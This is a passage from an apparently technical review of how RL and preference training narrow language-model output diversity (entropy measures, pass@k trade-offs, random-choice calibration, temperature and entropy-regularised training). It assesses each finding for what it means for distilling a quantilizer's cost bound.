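For example, suppose a model uses one strategy 90% of the time, with a 20% success rate, and another 10% of the time, with an 80% success rate. Training shifts probability to the better strategy. Entropy rises from 0.33 nats to 0.69 when the two are equally likely, then falls toward zero. At the peak, the better strategy is five times as likely as at the start, so effective q has dropped to 0.2 even though entropy has doubled.

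Something similar may have contributed to the rise in ENVS, since the base policy's usual actions seldom solved the harder tasks. But ARPO's entropy fell even though it also shifts probability toward success.

### Variation in wording and variation in strategy

Developers of reasoning models usually track token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. It combines two kinds of variation that matter very differently to a quantilizer. If every solution belongs to exactly one strategy, then

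H(solution) = H(strategy) + average of H(solution | strategy).

The last term covers different ways of writing out the same strategy, and it can grow while the number of strategies shrinks. Liu constructs a case in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.14 nats, which is equivalent to going from 16 equally likely strategies to about 8.5. The numbers come from a mathematical example in the paper's code, not from a trained language model. A developer who watched only token entropy would conclude that the model had become more varied.

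If harm depends only on the strategy, variation in wording adds no safety, as in the earlier example of 100 wordings of one plan. Strategy entropy is therefore the more relevant measure, but it does not determine effective q either. Suppose a model starts with 16 equally likely strategies and its strategy entropy falls to 2.14. It may now choose evenly among eight or nine of them, each about twice as likely as before, or one strategy may now have a probability of 46%, more than seven times its original value.

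Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, looked for this difference in real models. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems with six reinforcement learning methods, grouped the correct solutions by core strategy, and had people audit the grouping. The effective number of strategies fell under every method they could assess, to between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's number. Token entropy predicted accuracy poorly. The GTPO method brought token entropy close to zero early in training, but the models kept about 85% of their effective number of strategies.

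These two findings are compatible because token entropy is an average over many tokens. An average of 0.01 nats over a 300-token solution adds up to 3 nats, enough for about 20 equally likely solutions. But a model could keep 85% of its strategies per problem and still lose all variety, if it used 1.18 on average before training and exactly one afterwards. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size.

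d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided the need for a judge by building problems whose checker identifies the kind of solution as well as whether it is correct. The problems include coloring graphs, writing Python programs and combining numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons its correct answers became less varied. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

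The outputs of large commercial models can also be very concentrated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 graph-coloring problems, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average.

The proposed remedy, Re:Max, stores one correct example of each kind of solution the model finds and trains on the stored kinds equally often. The model can therefore keep learning from a rare kind even if it never samples that kind again. Averaged over the five problem types, a small Qwen model trained with Re:Max was 90% more likely to solve a problem within eight attempts than one trained with an ordinary method, and its effective number of solution kinds was 1.9 times as high.

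For a quantilizer, equal practice has the same drawback as equal weight on ENVS's branches. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an unusual solution may be risky or costly even if it passes the check. An ordinary KL penalty, which aims to keep the base proportions, did better than Re:Max on the Python problems and one other kind, where the base model's outputs were already varied. Averaged over the three kinds of problem the researchers could compare, however, the KL penalty gave lower accuracy than Re:Max for the same variety.

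### Narrowing that spreads to unsolved problems

Skobelev and colleagues found that a model can learn the right amount of variety on some survey questions and apply it to others. Loss of variety can also spread from some questions to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the different final answers a model gave to each mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the number the base model gave in the same number of samples. Final answers are convenient to count because rewording a solution doesn't change them, and because the base model gave fewer than 50 different ones per problem on average, even with many samples.

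The trained models gave fewer distinct answers than the base models, including on problems they had never solved. GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group of answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The loss of variety on unsolved problems must therefore have come from training on other problems. The size of the effect is less certain, because a trained model and its base model may leave different problems unsolved.

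Song and colleagues tested a remedy that lowers the reward for an answer when other answers in the same batch match it. The table gives the average number of different answers in a batch of eight.

| Method | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| GRPO with a penalty for repetition | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The penalty made no difference on solved problems but added variety on unsolved ones. It does not depend on the base model's probabilities, so it can favor answers that the base model would rarely give.

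In Liu's model, training on one problem can harm another only because the two share strategies. If each problem had its own policy, exact training would never lower the chance of solving any of them. Checking effective q only on the training prompts is therefore not enough when distilling a quantilizer. A policy may match its target on those prompts and still have concentrated on a few actions in situations where the selection procedure found no examples.

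### One attempt and many attempts

Many researchers measure variety indirectly, by comparing success in one attempt with success in several, as Kruszewski and colleagues did for Lean proofs. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked both while fine-tuning two small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Success in one attempt kept rising, but success within four or 32 attempts peaked early and then fell. The models increasingly gave the same solution to a problem each time.

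An example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems. It solves 50% of them in one attempt and 99.6% within eight. If further training raises one chance to 100% and lowers the other to 10%, the averages become 55% and 78%. The second model is better on average, but it has become so committed to a wrong answer on one problem that extra attempts help much less. In general, if e is the chance of failing a problem in one attempt, the average success within k attempts (for k of at least 2) is at most

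1 − (mean(e)² + Var(e))^{k/2}.

Training that lowers the average failure rate can therefore still lower this limit if failure rates become more unequal.

The same pattern appears after reinforcement learning.

| Source and model | Comparison | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, fine-tuning | Best to last version | Rose during training | 76.0% to 73.7% (8 attempts) |
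| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | Base to trained | 36.0% to 77.2% | 94.8% to 92.6% (64 attempts) |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B, GRPO | Best to last version | 38.5% to 38.1% | 63.4% to 59.3% (32 attempts) |
| Song and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Best to last version | 21.8% to 19.6% | 47.4% to 36.2% (32 attempts) |

Comparisons with the best version somewhat exaggerate the decline, because the best of many measurements is partly due to luck. The repetition penalty reduced the decline for the Llama model, which finished at 41.0% within 32 attempts with the penalty and 36.2% without it.

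*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that training causes this loss. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models at one, five and ten attempts, and finds that models that improve with one attempt usually also improve with several. Ten attempts may be too few to reveal the problem. In published results that Liu cites, Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO led the base model on a set of competition problems by 14.9 percentage points with one attempt, 10.4 with 16 and 3.0 with 64. With 256 attempts, the base model led by 0.8 points.

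Liu argues that such a trade-off is unavoidable when each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, because taking probability from any strategy then lowers success on those problems. The title's claim that every gain has a price fails without such a condition, as one of Liu's examples shows. Suppose three strategies solve three problems at the following rates.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
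|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Each strategy is best for some problem. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time solves the three problems at rates of 96%, 94% and 50%. Switching entirely to C keeps the first rate at 96% and raises the others to 96% and 100%. The model then uses one strategy instead of two but does no worse on any problem. A quantilizer that made this switch would lose its guarantee if C was rare under the base distribution.

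Dang and colleagues' remedy is to average the network's weights from early and late in fine-tuning. The averaged model did better than the late one, whether given one attempt or many. Sampling at a higher temperature also added variety but made single attempts less accurate. When a reward model or a majority vote chose among several answers to harder mathematics problems, the averaged model's advantage was 5 to 7%.

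Averaging the weights of an early and a late model produces a new policy that may give some outputs a higher probability than either model does, so averaging does not by itself limit how likely an output can become. Choosing at random between the two models for each answer would give a partial limit. If the late model makes an output 100 times as likely as the early model does, using each model half the time makes it 50.5 times as likely.

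## Chat models asked to choose at random

Requests for a random choice directly test whether a single trained policy can sample from a prescribed distribution, as a distilled quantilizer would have to do. If a model is asked for a random weekday, each of the five days should come up 20% of the time, whereas nobody knows exactly how often each correct proof or program should appear among a model's answers.

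Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, gave chat models 102 requests for random items and sampled 100 answers to each. Asked for a weekday, Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" 80% of the time, which is four times the correct share, or an effective q of 0.25. Asked for a city, Gemma-3-27B gave one of its four most common answers 74% of the time. On average, Qwen3-14B gave about 11 different answers per request, and Gemma-3-27B gave about six.

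### Pretrained models and their chat versions

A chat model starts as a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 with Meta's chat version and three versions trained with Tulu, an open recipe. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

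The pretrained model's answers were fairly even, but every fine-tuned version gave 7 too often, and Meta's chat model gave it most of the time. The fine-tuned versions' χ² distance from equal proportions was roughly ten times the pretrained model's, or more. The pretrained model also gave 7 most often, and people tend to pick it too, so fine-tuning may have amplified an existing bias. Larger models answered less evenly than smaller ones, both before and after fine-tuning.

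When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the overall frequencies became much more even, but the fine-tuned models avoided repeating numbers. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain no repeats only 0.15% of the time, yet lists with no repeats were the most common kind for every fine-tuned version. A model that always listed ten different numbers in random order would produce each number equally often overall, but each such list would be about 650 times as likely as under independent draws. So correct frequencies are not enough for a quantilizer that makes several decisions in one conversation.

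West and Potts also had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. The opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and chose the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the model hid in one of seven places and the opponent searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
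|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, fine-tuned on examples only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Even the pretrained model was somewhat predictable. The fine-tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single article and across articles. But Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

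*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates variety from quality, using 108 open-ended programming tasks in which a program only had to run without errors and return a result. Among programs that ran, those from preference-trained models were less varied. But so many more of their programs ran that these models still produced more distinct working programs. This is useful to someone who wants many ideas, but it is not evidence about the cost bound.

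### How a modest preference becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace part of the loss to the objective of preference training. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The usual method fits a reward to these choices, which makes the rewards differ by ln(p/(1 − p)). It then maximizes reward minus β times the reverse KL from a reference model, here written γ. The best policy satisfies

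π(A)/π(B) = (γ(A)/γ(B)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that skips the separate reward model, has the same best policy.

If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' proportions. But Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table gives the resulting probability of A.

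| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

A slight preference could also produce the result for weekdays. If the reference model gave all five days equally often and 57% of raters preferred Wednesday to each of the others, the best policy with β = 0.1 would answer "Wednesday" 81% of the time.

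Near-certainty weakens the cost bound more when there are many alternatives. In the 10,000-action example, suppose raters prefer the costly action to each of the others by 60 to 40. The expected cost is about 57 with β = 0.1, below the 0.01-quantilizer's limit of 100. It rises to about 2,500 with β = 0.05 and almost 10,000 with β = 0.01.

As with the graded rewards that GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed, the best policy is itself collapsed. But this cannot explain the whole effect in Llama, because the Tulu version fine-tuned only on examples, without preference training, also gave too many 7s.

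Amplifying a majority can also be useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, a policy that follows the majority makes fewer errors than an individual rater. But when the request is for a random weekday, there is no error to correct.

### Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the sampling **temperature**, T, makes answers more varied. For a single choice, sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Raising T requires no further training, but it can only flatten the distribution that training produced.

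Suppose the base model produces three acceptable outputs, A, B and C, and one unacceptable output, X. Training has concentrated the policy on A, although the base model produces B three times as often as A. The last row of the table shows what a quantilizer that accepts A, B and C would do.

| Policy | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Trained policy, T = 1 | 90% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
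| Trained policy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Trained policy, T = 5 | 42.8% | 26.4% | 19.8% | 11.0% |
| Filtered model | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% | 0 |

Raising the temperature changes the ratio of two probabilities from π(a)/π(b) to (π(a)/π(b))^(1/T). A ratio above 1 stays above 1 at every temperature, so A remains more common than B. X becomes 110 times as likely at T = 5 as at T = 1. Effective q improves from 0.11 to 0.23, but the filtered model has an effective q of 0.60 and never fails. Using a checker to discard every X would still leave A more common than B.

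Raising the temperature does more damage to long outputs, because language models apply it at every token. Suppose a model gives one sensible next token a probability of 99.9% and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 1,000 nonsensical ones. At T = 1, an output of 200 tokens has an 82% chance of containing no nonsense. At T = 1.4, the chance of nonsense at each token rises to 4.9%, and only about one output in 24,000 contains none. At T = 2, half of all tokens are nonsensical. When Slocum and colleagues sampled short stories from a DPO-trained model at T = 1.4, the model produced many strings that were not words.

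In the experiment with random integers, West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller fine-tuned models until they had at least as much entropy as the pretrained model. The fine-tuned models' valid answers were still less evenly distributed than the pretrained model's, and much of the added randomness produced invalid answers. Shypula and colleagues likewise found that very high temperatures reduced the variety of working programs.

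Baldelli and colleagues tested whether changing the temperature helps 12 chat models draw numbers from a wider range of named distributions. They tried seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5. At T = 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time. They then chose the temperature that had worked best for each request, which a developer could not know in advance. Even so, only the smallest model matched the distributions more closely this way than with either of the researchers' two training methods.

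A prompt that asks the model to write a random-looking string and derive its choice from it reduced GPT-OSS-20B's error from 0.77 to 0.31 on distributions with unfamiliar parameters, while training reduced it to about 0.06. Several other models could not follow the procedure. Qwen3-14B gave a valid number only about half the time, and Qwen3-4B less than 1% of the time.

### Separate entropy terms in preference training

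A KL penalty does two things at once. It rewards the policy for its own entropy and for giving outputs that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two separately, with α for entropy and β for likelihood under the reference model. For two answers, the best policy then satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (γ(A)/γ(B))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

Setting α = 1 stops the policy from amplifying majorities. If the reference model outputs A and B equally often and 60% of raters prefer A, the policy outputs A 60% of the time.

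The first factor is a problem for a quantilizer because it flattens the reference probabilities when α is larger than β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, if the reference model gives one output 100 times as often as another that raters like equally well, the trained policy gives it only 1.6 times as often. With the same values, if 99 equally good actions each have a reference probability of about 1% and another equally good action has a probability of one in a billion, the rare action's probability would rise to about 0.2%, a two-million-fold increase.

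Setting both weights to 1 would keep the reference ratios and avoid the amplification. But this is a standard KL penalty at 10 to 100 times its usual strength, so the policy would gain much less from preference training. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this trade-off.

The separate entropy term works like a temperature of α/β applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens, so unlike token-level temperature, it preserves the order of outputs by probability. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with this method and got varied stories with much less nonsense than from DPO at a raised temperature. They also report higher accuracy over repeated attempts at hard mathematics problems, and confidence that better matched accuracy on factual questions. None of these experiments tests whether outputs follow a stated distribution.

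Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, go further and maximize entropy directly, subject to a minimum average reward. The best policy has the form

π(a) = exp(λ·r(a))/Z,

where r(a) is the reward, λ sets how strongly the policy favors high rewards, and Z rescales as before. The reference model has dropped out completely. An acceptable output becomes as likely as any other with the same reward, even if the reference model never produces it, so effective q can be zero. A second version also limits the KL from the reference model, but it still flattens the reference probabilities.

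Pan and colleagues tested four models on a set of conversation questions, and with every model both versions gave more varied answers than ordinary preference training. Slocum's method usually increased variety too, but on Llama-3.1-8B its answers were the least varied of any method compared. Pan and colleagues tested only diversity and quality. Their stated ideal is to make all satisfactory outputs equally likely.

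### Training on known distributions

Baldelli and colleagues instead trained models on distributions whose probabilities they could calculate. In each prompt, they asked for one number from a named distribution with given parameters, such as a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. They trained on 1,988 prompts from 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 other families. Some of the test families resemble the training ones, but others are quite different, such as a mixture with four separate peaks.

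One method, soft-target training, uses the exact probabilities. If 30% of the target's probability is on answers that start with a particular token, the model learns to give that token a 30% probability. The method does this after every partial answer, minimizing forward KL. The other method, hard-target training, draws numbers from the distribution and fine-tunes the model on them as ordinary examples. It makes fresh draws each time a prompt comes up, for a total of 32 per prompt. Someone distilling a quantilizer would normally have to use this method, because the selection procedure supplies samples rather than probabilities.

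Both methods reduced the typical error by a factor of two to four on the unfamiliar families and on familiar families with new parameters. The error is the average distance between the sampled numbers and where they should be, divided by the width of the target's central 90%. The table shows what soft-target training did to four of the 12 models.

| Model | Error on unfamiliar families | Different answers per 100 open-ended requests | School mathematics problems solved |
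|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 to 0.177 | 22.5 to 39.1 | 69% to 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 to 0.097 | 10.9 to 49.1 | 86% to 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.247 to 0.135 | 7.4 to 31.8 | 90% to 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 to 0.149 | 36.2 to 73.0 | 62% to 2% |

The models had learned more than the wording of the training prompts. When the researchers reworded the requests, each trained model's worst result was still better than the original model's best.

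The benefit extended to requests in ordinary language, which the training did not include. Qwen3-14B's most common weekday fell from 80% of its answers to about 40%, still twice the correct share. Gemma-3-27B's top four cities fell from 74% of its answers to 15% with soft-target training and to 24% with hard-target training.

Training also had drawbacks. The two Llama models gave fewer different answers to open-ended requests, even though they spread their probability over about as many first tokens as before, or more. The researchers also asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over four positions. Among usable questions, most models came closer to an even spread after training, but soft-target training made seven of the 12 models produce fewer usable questions. GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly all its ability to solve school mathematics problems.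 The researchers suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made models less likely to reason at length.

Better fidelity did not always come with more variety on open-ended requests. When Baldelli and colleagues extended soft-target training of Qwen3-14B from 189 steps to 2,016, the model's error on familiar families with new parameters fell from 0.074 to 0.044. But the typical number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of its probability on open-ended requests also fell, from 211 to 54.

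The training distributions also matter. An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues (2024) trains models to choose evenly from lists such as fruits, dates and baby names. Baldelli and colleagues found that it reduced Qwen3-14B's average forward KL per token on the unfamiliar families from 3.27 to 1.80 nats, while soft-target training reduced it to 0.31. They suggest that a model trained only on equal probabilities does not learn to reproduce unequal ones, which a quantilizer usually needs.

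On the lists from Zhang's method, however, soft-target training reduced Qwen3-14B's share of on-list answers from 80% to 65%. Some lists were incomplete, so not all of the new off-list answers were wrong, but the training did add errors on the complete lists.

Of the remedies based on further training, soft-target training has the most direct evidence that it makes models follow stated distributions. But the measurements are averages, so they do not determine effective q. After this training, about 0.2% of Qwen3-14B's answers on the unfamiliar families were still invalid. These invalid answers make effective q strictly zero, so a developer would need a checker to discard them.

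The soft-target method also simplifies its targets, which barely affects the measured error. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the target covers a range containing about 618,000 numbers with five decimal places, but keeps only 1,001 of them. A model that copied the target perfectly would produce most of these about 600 times as often as exact rounding would. It would produce the two end points about 30,000 times as often, because they also include the probability of everything beyond them. The simplification is harmless only if neighboring numbers have the same effect.

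### Training on people's answers

The fine-tuning on survey answers and human-written programs by Skobelev and colleagues is closer to ordinary distillation, because nobody knows the exact target probabilities. They find that such training can leave a model either too concentrated or too varied. Let p(a) be the target probability of answer a, and let b(a) be the average error in the model's probability over many training runs. The expected chance that two of the model's answers match, minus the target's chance, is

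Σ Var(π(a)) + Σ b(a)² + 2·Σ p(a)·b(a).

The first two terms are never negative. Suppose the target gives two answers equally often, and training produces a 60–40 split in favor of either one with equal chance. The error averages to zero across training runs, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. The third term can be negative enough to outweigh the others when the model gives common answers too little probability. If the target is 90–10 and the model always learns 80–20, its answers match 68% of the time instead of 82%.

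In the programming experiment, the four models' programs ranged from 26% less similar to one another than human solutions to 64% more similar before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the models toward the human level from both directions. A method that only adds entropy would have made the overly varied models worse.

These experiments compare variety with a target level, which is stricter than checking only whether variety increased. But the chance that two answers match does not show which answers are common. Suppose the target gives answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. Two answers from the same source match 38% of the time for both the target and the model, so the model looks perfectly calibrated by this measure, although it gives C two and a half times as often as it should.
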